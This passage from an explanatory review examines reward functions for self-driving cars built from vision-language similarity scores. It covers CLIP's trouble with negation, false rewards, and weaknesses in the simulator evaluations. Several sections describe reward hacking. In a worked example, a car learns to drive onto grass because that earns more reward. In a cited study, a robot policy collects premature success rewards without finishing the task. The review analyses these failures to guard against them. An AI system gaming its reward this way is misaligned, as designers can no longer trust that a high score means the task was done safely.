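A filter on actions, by contrast, gives the policy no way to trade the margin for reward. In the example with a limit of −1, if the policy commands an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared, the filter makes the car brake at that rate instead. Xu, Grizzle and colleagues (2016), in *Correctness Guarantees for the Composition of Lane Keeping and Adaptive Cruise Control*, proved that barriers enforced this way keep a car within its safety limits. Their method can treat an existing controller as a black box, so in principle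 that controller could be a trained policy.

The guarantee holds only if the car starts in a safe state, the equations describe its motion correctly, the measurements are accurate, and there is always an available action that satisfies the condition. It also covers only the dangers included in h, so a barrier for following distance does not protect a pedestrian crossing from the side.

Using a barrier only in the reward can also make learning harder. In a robot navigation experiment from *Guided by Guardrails* (2025), an agent trained that way behaved randomly. An agent trained with a filter learned to reach its goal but not to avoid obstacles by itself, because the filter did that for it.

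*CBF-RL* (2025) uses both a barrier reward and a filter during training, then removes the filter. A humanoid robot trained this way avoided obstacles and climbed stairs in the real world. Without the filter, however, the mathematical guarantee no longer applies, so evidence that the policy is safe has to come from tests.

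## What image-text scores miss in a driving scene

An image-text score may not change in response to a danger that no goal sentence mentions, much as a barrier function protects a car only from the dangers in its formula. Even when a sentence mentions the danger, CLIP may misinterpret the wording, or the image may not show enough to reveal it.

### Dangers the sentences leave out

Huang and colleagues plotted VLM-RL's similarities to its two sentences during three driving failures:

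| Event | Similarity to "the road is clear with no car accidents" | Similarity to "two cars have collided with each other on the road" | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end collision | Falls gradually | Rises | Falls |
| Side collision | Hardly changes | Peaks sharply | Dips |
| Leaving the road | Falls | Falls | Almost flat |

Only the rear-end collision changed both similarities as intended. In the side collision, the contrast dipped because of the negative goal alone, so a reward based only on the positive goal would have missed the crash.

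When the car left the road, the pictures matched both sentences less well, perhaps because both mention a road, and the two drops largely cancelled out. Subtracting one similarity from the other is useful when a change in lighting affects both, but here it hid a danger. With the same negative sentence, LORD's reward would have risen as the car drove off the road.

Three examples can't show how often these failures happen. VLM-RL also uses hand-written rules to guard against leaving the road. The lane-centre factor falls as the car drifts, and the episode ends when the car is 3 metres from the centre line.

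It has no such factor for pedestrians. In one *DriveVLM-RL* experiment, Huang and colleagues retrained three policies without any collision penalties. Hitting another vehicle still ended the episode, but hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist did not, so the policies had little reason to avoid these people unless the rest of the reward responded to them.

| Reward | Collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists during training | Share of episodes with a vehicle collision |
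|---|---:|---:|
| VLM-RL | 608 | 0.17 |
| ChatScene | 556 | 0.81 |
| DriveVLM-RL | 476 | 0.23 |

VLM-RL was the best at avoiding vehicles but the worst at avoiding other road users, as one would expect from its sentences. Even ChatScene, which has no image-text score, hit fewer people, although it also drove more slowly. DriveVLM-RL, which adds a risk sentence when it detects a person or a bicycle, hit the fewest. But its advantage is uncertain because its three runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 176 collisions.

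Ye and colleagues suggest adding more negative goals to LORD, such as running a red light or occupying an emergency lane. They couldn't try this in highway-env, which lacks such details. If the reward used the average similarity to all the goals, a longer list would also weaken the effect of each one. With ten sentences, a rise of 0.10 in one similarity would change the average by only 0.01. Using the highest similarity would avoid this, but a single sentence that fits ordinary traffic too well could then dominate the reward.

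### Goals that contain the word "no"

VLM-RL's positive goal mentions "no car accidents", and DriveMind's starting pair includes "no collisions occur". Both phrases name the event they are meant to exclude, which is risky because CLIP often treats a sentence containing "no" much like the same sentence without it.

Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, tested how well models handle negation with a benchmark called NegBench. In one task, a model chooses the correct description of a picture from four options, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. On photographs from the VOC2007 collection, CLIP was right 82 per cent of the time when the correct description named something in the picture, but only 3 per cent of the time when it stated that something was absent.

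CLIP did so much worse than guessing because the wrong answers often named objects that were present. If a photograph shows a dog and no cat, the correct answer might be "This image does not include a cat". CLIP tends to give a higher score to "This image does not include a dog", because the word "dog" matches the picture. By the same logic, CLIP could score "no car accidents" as a good match for a picture of a crash.

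Larger models did no better. Alhamoud and colleagues compared versions with 86 million, 307 million and 632 million parameters, as well as two newer designs, SigLIP and AIMV2. They didn't test the billion-parameter model that VLM-RL and DriveMind use, but their results give little reason to expect size alone to solve the problem.

Training CLIP further on millions of captions that mention absent objects raised its accuracy on another set of photographs from 39 to 54 per cent, though it still got nearly half the questions wrong. Further training on the original captions lowered its accuracy to 35 per cent, so the gain came from the negated captions and not from extra training in general.

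Researchers disagree about the cause. Alhamoud and colleagues mainly blame the training data, and *Not Just What's There* (2026) cites an estimate that at most 0.7 per cent of training captions contain a negation. *Bi-MCQ* (2026) argues that how these models compare images with text is also at fault, since problems persist after training on negated captions. *Not Just What's There* adds a separate component for negation and leaves CLIP unchanged to preserve its other abilities.

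NegBench doesn't test rewards, so its relevance to these driving systems is an inference. The VLM-RL traces are consistent with that inference but don't confirm it. In the side collision, the words "car accidents" in the positive goal may have kept the similarity to that goal from falling. But the similarity did fall in the rear-end collision, so the positive goal has some use.

The effect on VLM-RL may also be small in an obvious crash. Suppose the crash raises the similarity to the negative goal by 0.10 and would lower the similarity to "the road is clear" by 0.04. The contrast would fall by 0.07. If the words "car accidents" cancelled the 0.04 drop, the contrast would still fall by 0.05, which is more than enough to reduce the target speed from its maximum to zero. A near miss changes the similarities less, so losing part of the signal could matter more.

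DriveMind's starting pair of goals looks more vulnerable. Without the word "no", the positive goal becomes "collisions occur", which might fit a crash better than the negative goal, "the car is about to crash". The reward could then rise during a collision. This would matter only until DriveMind writes its first new sentences.

The problem doesn't affect LORD's image version because its collision sentence contains no negation. Its text version uses the phrase "No foreseeable collision in 5s", but with SentenceBERT instead of CLIP. Alhamoud and colleagues found that a text-only model of this type separated negated sentences from affirmative ones much more clearly than CLIP.

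Researchers could easily test VLM-RL directly by scoring the same crash recordings with and without the words "with no car accidents" in the prompt, then comparing how much the scores change when the crash happens.

### Missing motion and unfamiliar images

Unlike LORD's video version, VLM-RL scores still images, so it sets the same target speed whether the lorry ahead is pulling away or braking hard.

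In DriveVLM-RL, a VLM called Qwen3-VL writes the risk sentences using several recent frames. CLIP then compares a sentence such as "a pedestrian is crossing the road ahead" with only the latest frame. Movement can therefore affect the wording, but CLIP can't check from one frame whether the pedestrian is walking or standing still.

Image style also matters, because CLIP learned from internet pictures, few of which resemble a colour-coded map of traffic. Ye and colleagues replaced highway-env's rectangles with pictures of cars, but still suspected that simulated images limited LORD's performance.

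When Huang and colleagues tested DriveVLM-RL with the risk sentences scored against top-down images instead of camera images, the success rate fell from 0.57 to 0.43. The lower figure comes from a single training run, and the three runs of the full system had a standard deviation of 0.15, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

*CLIP-RLDrive* (2024) adapts CLIP to driving images by training it on scenes from a junction without traffic lights, each paired with a suitable instruction. The car receives a reward when its action matches the instruction that CLIP selects. This should help with unfamiliar images, but someone has to decide the right instruction for each training scene, which loses much of the convenience of using CLIP unchanged.

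### Small differences between raw scores

VLM-RL maps a raw-score range of only 0.03 onto its whole range of target speeds, so a small error in either similarity can change the target speed a lot.

A wider range reduces this sensitivity but can hide useful differences. In *DriveVLM-RL*, Huang and colleagues give −0.1 and 0.2 as example limits, a range ten times as wide as VLM-RL's. On frames without a risk sentence, a raw score of −0.03 would set the target at 23 per cent of top speed, and a score of 0 at 33 per cent. In VLM-RL, the same scores set the target at zero and at top speed.

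With the wider limits, the largest CLIP model's score of −0.14 for a side collision would still set the target to zero, but smaller score changes before a crash would affect the target much less. Changing the limits can't make the scores more accurate, so engineers have to choose between amplifying errors and weakening warnings.

The underlying scores can be poor even in a simple task. *MARVL* (2026) found that CLIP's image vectors aligned only weakly with the vectors of the matching text in a task where a simulated robot presses a button.

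### Wrongly high and wrongly low rewards

An image-text reward can be too high in a bad situation (a false positive) or too low in a good one (a false negative). In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024; not the VLM-RL team) studied both errors in three game-like environments. They rewarded policies for following written instructions, and computed the rewards with models further trained on recordings of expert play.

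The models often gave high scores to behaviour that didn't follow the instruction. Similarity scores stayed high even when "do not" was added to the instruction, the recording was reversed or two tasks were put in the wrong order. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the policy received rewards even for falling off cliffs. These results are more direct evidence that negation can corrupt a reward, although they don't come from driving.

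The table compares policies trained on the game's own reward with policies that also received a model's reward. Pixl2R scores the current frame, ELLM− scores changes over time, and BiMI corrects for false positives.

| Reward | *Montezuma's Revenge* | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Game's own reward | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| With Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| With ELLM− | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
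| With Pixl2R and BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| With ELLM− and BiMI | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.4 |

Without the correction, adding the model's reward never improved the score, and it greatly reduced the scores in Minigrid and Crafter.

Huang, Liu and colleagues compared false negatives with false positives by adding each to a reward that was always correct. One version lost a percentage of its correct rewards. Another kept them all but added a small reward of 0.1 at the same percentage of locations on the map. The false positives did more damage, probably because a policy can collect easy, wrong rewards instead of looking for the difficult, correct ones.

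This supports the claim that false positives are worse, but the comparison was uneven. Suppose a map has 1,000 locations and 10 correct rewards. An error rate of 10 per cent removes about one correct reward but adds about 100 wrong ones. The tasks also had very few rewards, and Huang, Liu and colleagues admit that this may exaggerate the effect.

In driving, false positives and false negatives can both ruin a policy. Under VLM-RL, a false positive near a hazard encourages speed, which is more dangerous than a false negative that keeps the car almost still on an open road.

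BiMI gives a reward only once per instruction, when the similarity passes a high threshold, and reduces that reward if the model signals success too often. This worked well in Minigrid but not in Crafter. The method would be hard to use for safe driving, because an instruction like "avoid a collision" is never complete.

### How a policy can exploit the score

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the designer wanted. The trace of the car leaving the road suggests how this could happen in driving.

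If driving onto the grass doesn't end the episode, a car trained on LORD's reward could earn more there than on the road. For example, the similarity to the collision sentence might be 0.24 in traffic, for a reward of 0.76 per step, and 0.18 on the grass, for a reward of 0.82. Over 500 steps, the car would earn 380 points on the road and 410 on the grass.

Early in training, the car drives onto the grass by accident. Because this earns a higher reward, the algorithm makes the same actions more likely, until the car heads for the grass at the start of every drive. The training curve shows a rising reward and few collisions, but the car no longer drives on the road.

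Reward hacking is a bigger problem than random noise. Random errors tend to average out over many steps, but a policy can learn to repeat an error that raises its reward. A mistake that affects 1 per cent of ordinary frames may affect most of the frames the trained policy produces.

Huang and colleagues argue that multiplying the parts of the reward helps prevent this. In VLM-RL, the lane-centre factor would stop the car from gaining reward on the grass. But multiplication doesn't correct the semantic score, so a car can still gain reward by parking on a harmless street that CLIP scores too low.

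Wasif and colleagues say that DriveMind's new sentences prevent reward hacking in repetitive scenes. This is doubtful, because a policy that keeps returning to the same high-reward situation produces familiar frames, which don't trigger new sentences.

### What newer models improve

Newer vision-language models can answer questions about a video instead of only measuring similarity. They can account for movement and explain their judgements, and engineers can ask them about a specific danger. DriveVLM-RL uses some of these abilities in the descriptions it gets from Qwen3-VL.

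Pretrained models' judgements can make poor rewards. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) used a model's yes-or-no answers to train a simulated robot to assemble a nut. The model often reported success too early, and the policy learned to collect these rewards without ever completing the task.

*RoboReward* (2026) found similar mistakes in Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model built for robotics. The model gave full marks to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above a towel, and only two out of five to one that had opened a drawer.

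*Skeleton-and-Strategy Prompting* (2026) reports that models that answer questions about images also struggle with negation, and improves their answers by adding a reasoning outline to the prompt. *Negation Through Affirmation* (November 2026) continues work on the problem.

One simple way to reduce false positives is to require more confidence from the model. *VLAW* (2026) uses Qwen3-VL-4B, the same model as DriveVLM-RL, to judge whether a robot has succeeded. The model's yes-or-no answers reported success too often, so *VLAW* counts a success only if the model gives "yes" a probability above 0.8. This greatly reduced false positives on 40 human-labelled recordings. The equivalent in driving would be to treat a road as clear only when the model gives "clear" a high probability. But too strict a threshold could again produce a car that never moves.

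## What the simulator tests show across the cases

A reward's accuracy on individual frames does not determine how well the driver it trains will perform. The driving tests are therefore the more important evidence, but they differ in ways that make the published figures hard to compare.

### Four set-ups side by side

| | LORD | VLM-RL | DriveMind | DriveVLM-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | highway-env | CARLA | CARLA | CARLA |
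| What the policy receives | Table of up to 33 vehicles | Top-down image, own controls and speed, next 15 route points | Top-down image, own motion, next 10 route points | Top-down image, own controls and speed, next 15 route points |
| Actions | Choice of lane and target speed | Continuous steering, throttle and brake | Continuous steering, throttle and brake | Continuous steering, throttle and brake |
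| Other road users | Cars | 20 cars (0 or 40 in some tests) | 0, 20 or 40 cars | 20 cars, 20 pedestrians, 20 motorcycles, 20 bicycles |
| Policies trained per reward | One result reported | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Test drives | 17 per road | 10 routes per policy | Apparently 10 routes per policy | 10 routes per policy |
| Compared with | GRAD, a constant reward, DiLu | 13 other rewards | 14 other rewards | 11 other rewards |
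| Large model while driving | None | None | None | None |

LORD's highway results can't be compared with the others, because its car could neither stop nor leave the road. The three CARLA systems look much more alike, since they share a training town, a CLIP model and the rules for ending an episode.

The tests of the remaining systems have less in common. Found-RL was also trained in CARLA with three seeds, but Qu and colleagues compared training algorithms rather than rewards. The two main systems that write rewards as code used other simulators, AirSim for REvolve and highway-env for Han and colleagues' method.

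### Baselines carried over from one paper to another

DriveMind's main results table has 14 baseline rows with five averages each. All 70 averages are identical to those in VLM-RL's test table. The standard deviations match too, apart from some rounding and one figure for LORD-Speed, which is 0.05 instead of 0.08.

Wasif and colleagues write that they evaluated every baseline on the same hardware and software as DriveMind. But they almost certainly copied the baseline figures, because new training runs would not reproduce 70 averages exactly.

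The reward formulas in the paper's appendix are further evidence of this. The ChatScene reward given there penalises acceleration and collisions and adds a small constant, but doesn't reward speed or progress, so a parked car would earn the maximum. Yet the ChatScene car trained with SAC is reported to average 17.7 km/h and complete 73 per cent of its routes. The appendix also omits the "1 −" from LORD's reward, which would normally make an immediate crash the best policy.

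Copying published results is common and can be reasonable if the experiments match, but DriveMind's setup doesn't quite match VLM-RL's. DriveMind's policy receives ten route points spaced five metres apart, covering 50 metres of its route, and it trained in three levels of traffic. Either difference could explain why DriveMind had one more successful drive than VLM-RL.

*Sky-Drive* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2025), which presents a simulation platform built on CARLA, is the third paper to report VLM-RL's figures. A note under the table correctly attributes them to the earlier paper, but the column of collision speeds is headed "Collision Rate", so LORD-Speed appears to have a collision rate of 2.80. All three papers' figures come from one set of experiments, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

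### VLM-RL in mixed traffic

Among these papers, only *DriveVLM-RL*, by the same team, retrains VLM-RL. Huang and colleagues trained VLM-RL and ten other rewards from scratch in Town 2, and VLM-RL's success rate fell from 0.93 to 0.40. The usual 95 per cent interval for the fall is about 0.34 to 0.73, so it was not just bad luck on the test routes.

Several things changed between the two experiments:

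- Pedestrians, motorcycles and bicycles joined the 20 cars. The motorcycles follow closely and often cut in.
- VLM-RL apparently gained a penalty for collisions, which its original formula lacks.
- In the first paper, the team tested the best checkpoint from each training run. If they tested the final checkpoints in the second, that alone would lower the scores.

Harder traffic is the obvious explanation for the fall, but it can't be the whole story:

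| Reward | Success with cars only | Success in mixed traffic |
|---|---:|---:|
| VLM-RL | 0.93 | 0.40 |
| REvolve | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| REvolve Auto | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| ChatScene-PPO | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Chen-SAC | 0.08 | 0.50 |

With extra traffic, Chen-SAC rose from one of the worst rewards to second place, two drives behind DriveVLM-RL. The extra traffic should not have helped it, so something else about the training or the test must have changed.

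The retrained VLM-RL policies also did worse on empty roads. In the first paper, all three policies completed every route there. The retrained policies completed 77 per cent, and the figures are consistent with ten, nine and four successes out of ten. Their average speed fell from 23.8 to 17.9 km/h. None of them hit anything, so the failures came from leaving the lane, getting stuck or something similar.

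The results in unfamiliar towns changed even more.

| Town | VLM-RL, first paper | VLM-RL, retrained | DriveVLM-RL | ChatScene-PPO, retrained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

Each policy drove ten routes, so each of the last three columns represents 120 drives. ChatScene-PPO, whose reward is hand-written, completed 17 of the 120, VLM-RL completed 8, and DriveVLM-RL completed 7.

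Huang and colleagues acknowledge the low success rates but emphasise that DriveVLM-RL had the lowest collision speed in every unfamiliar town. That matters less than it seems, because most failures were not collisions. The published averages correspond to 34 collisions in DriveVLM-RL's 113 failed drives, so at least 79 drives must have failed for another reason. A policy that can't stay in its lane in a new town has a more basic problem than misjudging danger, and describing pedestrians better will not fix it.

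### Columns with the same name

"Route completion" has at least three meanings in these papers. VLM-RL reports it as the number of routes completed in training (4.4) and as the fraction of a route completed in testing (0.97).

Wasif and colleagues define route completion as the share of episodes in which the car reaches its goal without the episode ending early. A collision ends the episode, so route completion should equal their success rate, the share of episodes in which the car reaches the goal without a collision. But the version without the semantic contrast, for example, has a route completion of 0.82 and a success rate of 0.67, so the route completion figures are probably fractions of the route covered.

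*DriveVLM-RL* defines route completion as a count, but its test figures fit neither a count nor a fraction. On empty roads, ChatScene-PPO succeeded in 90 per cent of drives, so its route completion should be at least 0.90 on either measure, but the reported figure is 0.57. The paper evidently uses some other scale, so this figure isn't comparable with VLM-RL's 0.97.

The two papers also appear to report distance differently. On empty roads, the first lists 2,114 metres for VLM-RL, apparently a total for ten routes, and the second lists 191 metres, apparently an average per route.

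The differences in collision speed are the most misleading. Suppose a car makes 30 test drives of 400 steps each and crashes once, at 12 km/h. There are three ways to report this:

- Averaged over collisions, the speed is 12 km/h.
- Averaged over drives, with zeros for those without a crash, it is 0.4 km/h.
- Averaged over every step, it is 0.001 km/h.

VLM-RL's first test figures seem to use the second method. In *DriveVLM-RL*, Huang and colleagues use the third method for training and the first for testing, and they warn readers not to compare the training figures with the test figures. VLM-RL's test figure rose from 0.02 km/h in the first paper to 10.09 km/h in *DriveVLM-RL*, which would be a 500-fold increase if both were calculated the same way.

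Even within one table, the comparison is shaky because it rests on so few collisions. *DriveVLM-RL* highlights in its abstract a reduction in collision speed from 10.09 km/h for VLM-RL to 1.75 km/h. DriveVLM-RL had 0.20 ± 0.26 collisions per drive, which fits only five, one and zero collisions for its three policies. VLM-RL had 0.10 ± 0.10, which fits two, one and zero. The speeds therefore come from six collisions for DriveVLM-RL and three for VLM-RL.

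The averages also seem to treat collision-free policies inconsistently. DriveVLM-RL's 1.75 ± 3.02 requires two policies at or near 0 and a third at about 5.2 km/h, so its collision-free policy must have counted as 0. VLM-RL's 10.09 ± 5.93 is impossible if any of three policies counted as 0. If the averages exclude VLM-RL's collision-free policy but include DriveVLM-RL's, the comparison favours DriveVLM-RL, the new method.

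### Why a collision rate needs a distance

In the mixed-traffic tests, the VLM-RM policy had the best safety record, with no collisions in 30 drives, but it barely moved, averaging 0.08 km/h and 3.6 metres per drive.

VLM-RM's car had no collisions, but it drove only 108 metres, so its record is almost no evidence of how safely it drives. DriveVLM-RL's car had six collisions in about 5.6 kilometres, a little over one per kilometre. At that rate, the expected number of collisions in 108 metres would be 0.12, and VLM-RM's car would have an 89 per cent chance of hitting nothing.

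Dividing by distance is the natural correction, but the result depends on how one takes the average. These are training figures from mixed traffic:

| Reward | Episodes with a collision | Distance per episode (m) | Collisions per km, as published | Collision rate divided by distance, per km |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ChatScene-PPO | 0.817 | 672 | 1.66 | 1.22 |
| REvolve Auto | 0.930 | 1,284 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
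| VLM-RL | 0.407 | 807 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| DriveVLM-RL | 0.190 | 1,347 | 1.61 | 0.14 |

DriveVLM-RL is by far the safest according to the last column, but according to the published figures it is slightly worse than VLM-RL and twice as bad as REvolve Auto.

One likely reason is that the published figure averages the rates of individual episodes, which gives a very short episode as much weight as a long one. For example, if one episode ends in a crash after 100 metres and another covers 3,000 metres without a crash, their rates are 10 and 0 collisions per kilometre, and the average is 5. Over the two episodes combined, the car crashed once in 3.1 kilometres, a rate of 0.32.

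The last column shows how far the car drives per crash, which is more useful but also uncertain. The table lists 3.97 completed routes per episode for DriveVLM-RL, but a caption under the training curves gives 1.5 to 2. If the table's distance is also too high, DriveVLM-RL's advantage is smaller than it looks.

### Ten routes and three policies

Suppose a method succeeds in a fraction p of n independent drives. The standard error of its success rate is

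$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

DriveVLM-RL succeeded in 17 of 30 drives, a success rate of 0.57 with a standard error of 0.09. The approximate 95 per cent interval, 1.96 standard errors either side, runs from 0.39 to 0.75. VLM-RL succeeded in 12 drives, and its interval runs from 0.22 to 0.58. The difference between the two success rates is 0.17, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.42, so DriveVLM-RL may be much better than VLM-RL or slightly worse.

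This calculation treats the 30 drives as independent, but each group of ten comes from the same trained policy, so one bad training run would worsen all ten results. Treating each policy as a single measurement allows for this. DriveVLM-RL's three policies succeeded on seven, six and four of their ten routes, so their success rates have a standard deviation of 0.15. Dividing that by √3 and multiplying by 4.30, the factor for three measurements, gives an interval from 0.20 to 0.94.

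The same method gives VLM-RL an interval of zero width, because its three policies each succeeded on exactly four routes and the standard deviation is therefore 0. A fourth policy could still succeed on a different number of routes, since three training runs are too few to measure how much runs vary.

Small differences between the top-scoring methods mean even less. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 0.93 and 0.97, each method would need about 460 independent drives, and each had only 30. Thirty drives are enough to detect a large difference, such as that between a car that drives and one that stands still.

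More drives on the same ten routes would show more precisely how a policy handles those routes, but not how it handles others.

### What the tests leave out

In *DriveVLM-RL*, the simulator builds the policy's top-down image from its own exact labels. Huang and colleagues value this view because nothing blocks the line of sight. A real car would have to build the image from what its cameras detect, and they couldn't detect a pedestrian behind a parked van. The tests therefore measure how well the policy acts on nearly perfect information.

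DriveMind, as Wasif and colleagues describe it, differs in using a network to build the top-down image from camera and lidar data (lidar measures distance with laser pulses). Errors in that network could affect both the policy and the reward.

The simulator tests mostly leave out traffic rules. In the VLM-RL and DriveVLM-RL tests, a car could run every red light on its route and still succeed if it reached its destination without hitting anything.

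The real-world evidence consists of recordings. *DriveMind* scored individual dash-cam frames, and *DriveVLM-RL* scored one recording of a full-size vehicle driving around a stationary obstacle. In that recording, the reward was positive on clear road, turned negative as the vehicle neared the obstacle and recovered afterwards.

That is the right pattern, but the team calculated the scores after the drive, so the scores did not affect the steering. It is also unclear what triggered the larger VLM in this recording. According to the paper, the object detector calls it only for people, bicycles, motorcycles and animals, but here the VLM described the object only as "an obstacle".

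A closed-loop test would let the policy control the vehicle, so each action would change its next input. Small steering errors can then build up until the car is in a position that wasn't in the training data. Scoring the policy on a recording can't reveal this, because the recorded driver has already corrected every error.

Both teams list such tests as future work. Huang and colleagues have a Ford E-Transit van with automated controls, and the Sky-Drive platform can already connect to outside hardware. They plan to send simulated camera and lidar data to the van's computers and return the resulting commands to the simulator. This would test the hardware and its delays without putting anyone at risk, though the traffic would still be simulated.

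### What a standard benchmark would add

A public benchmark fixes the routes, traffic and scoring so that different teams' results can be compared. The CARLA Leaderboard penalises running red lights and stop signs as well as collisions, and it stages hazards that random traffic may not produce in ten short drives.

Bench2Drive, which Jia and colleagues released in 2024, uses 220 short CARLA routes. Each contains one of 44 kinds of situation, such as a merge, a sudden obstacle or a junction where the car has to give way. A drive counts as a success only if the car arrives in time without breaking a traffic rule. Results for each kind of situation would be especially useful for diagnosing problems with rewards based on sentences. If a policy failed mainly where pedestrians step out, that would suggest a gap in its goal sentences, whereas failures in every kind of situation would suggest a problem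 with basic control.

The larger number of routes would also make the estimated success rate more precise. For a single policy with a success rate of 0.57, the 95 per cent confidence interval would extend about 0.07 either side, compared with about 0.31 for ten routes. It would still take several training runs to show how reliable the reward is.

These policies would need new training before the test, because they were trained in one small town with no reward for obeying signals. Their scores should be compared with those of other planners that receive exact information about traffic, such as CaRL, not with those of systems that drive from cameras.

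Qu and colleagues came closest to this by testing Found-RL on NoCrash, an established CARLA benchmark, though they let the car pass through poles and fences. An easier first step would be for another team to retrain VLM-RL in both kinds of traffic, using its published code. That could show why VLM-RL's success rate fell by more than half and why Chen-SAC's rose.
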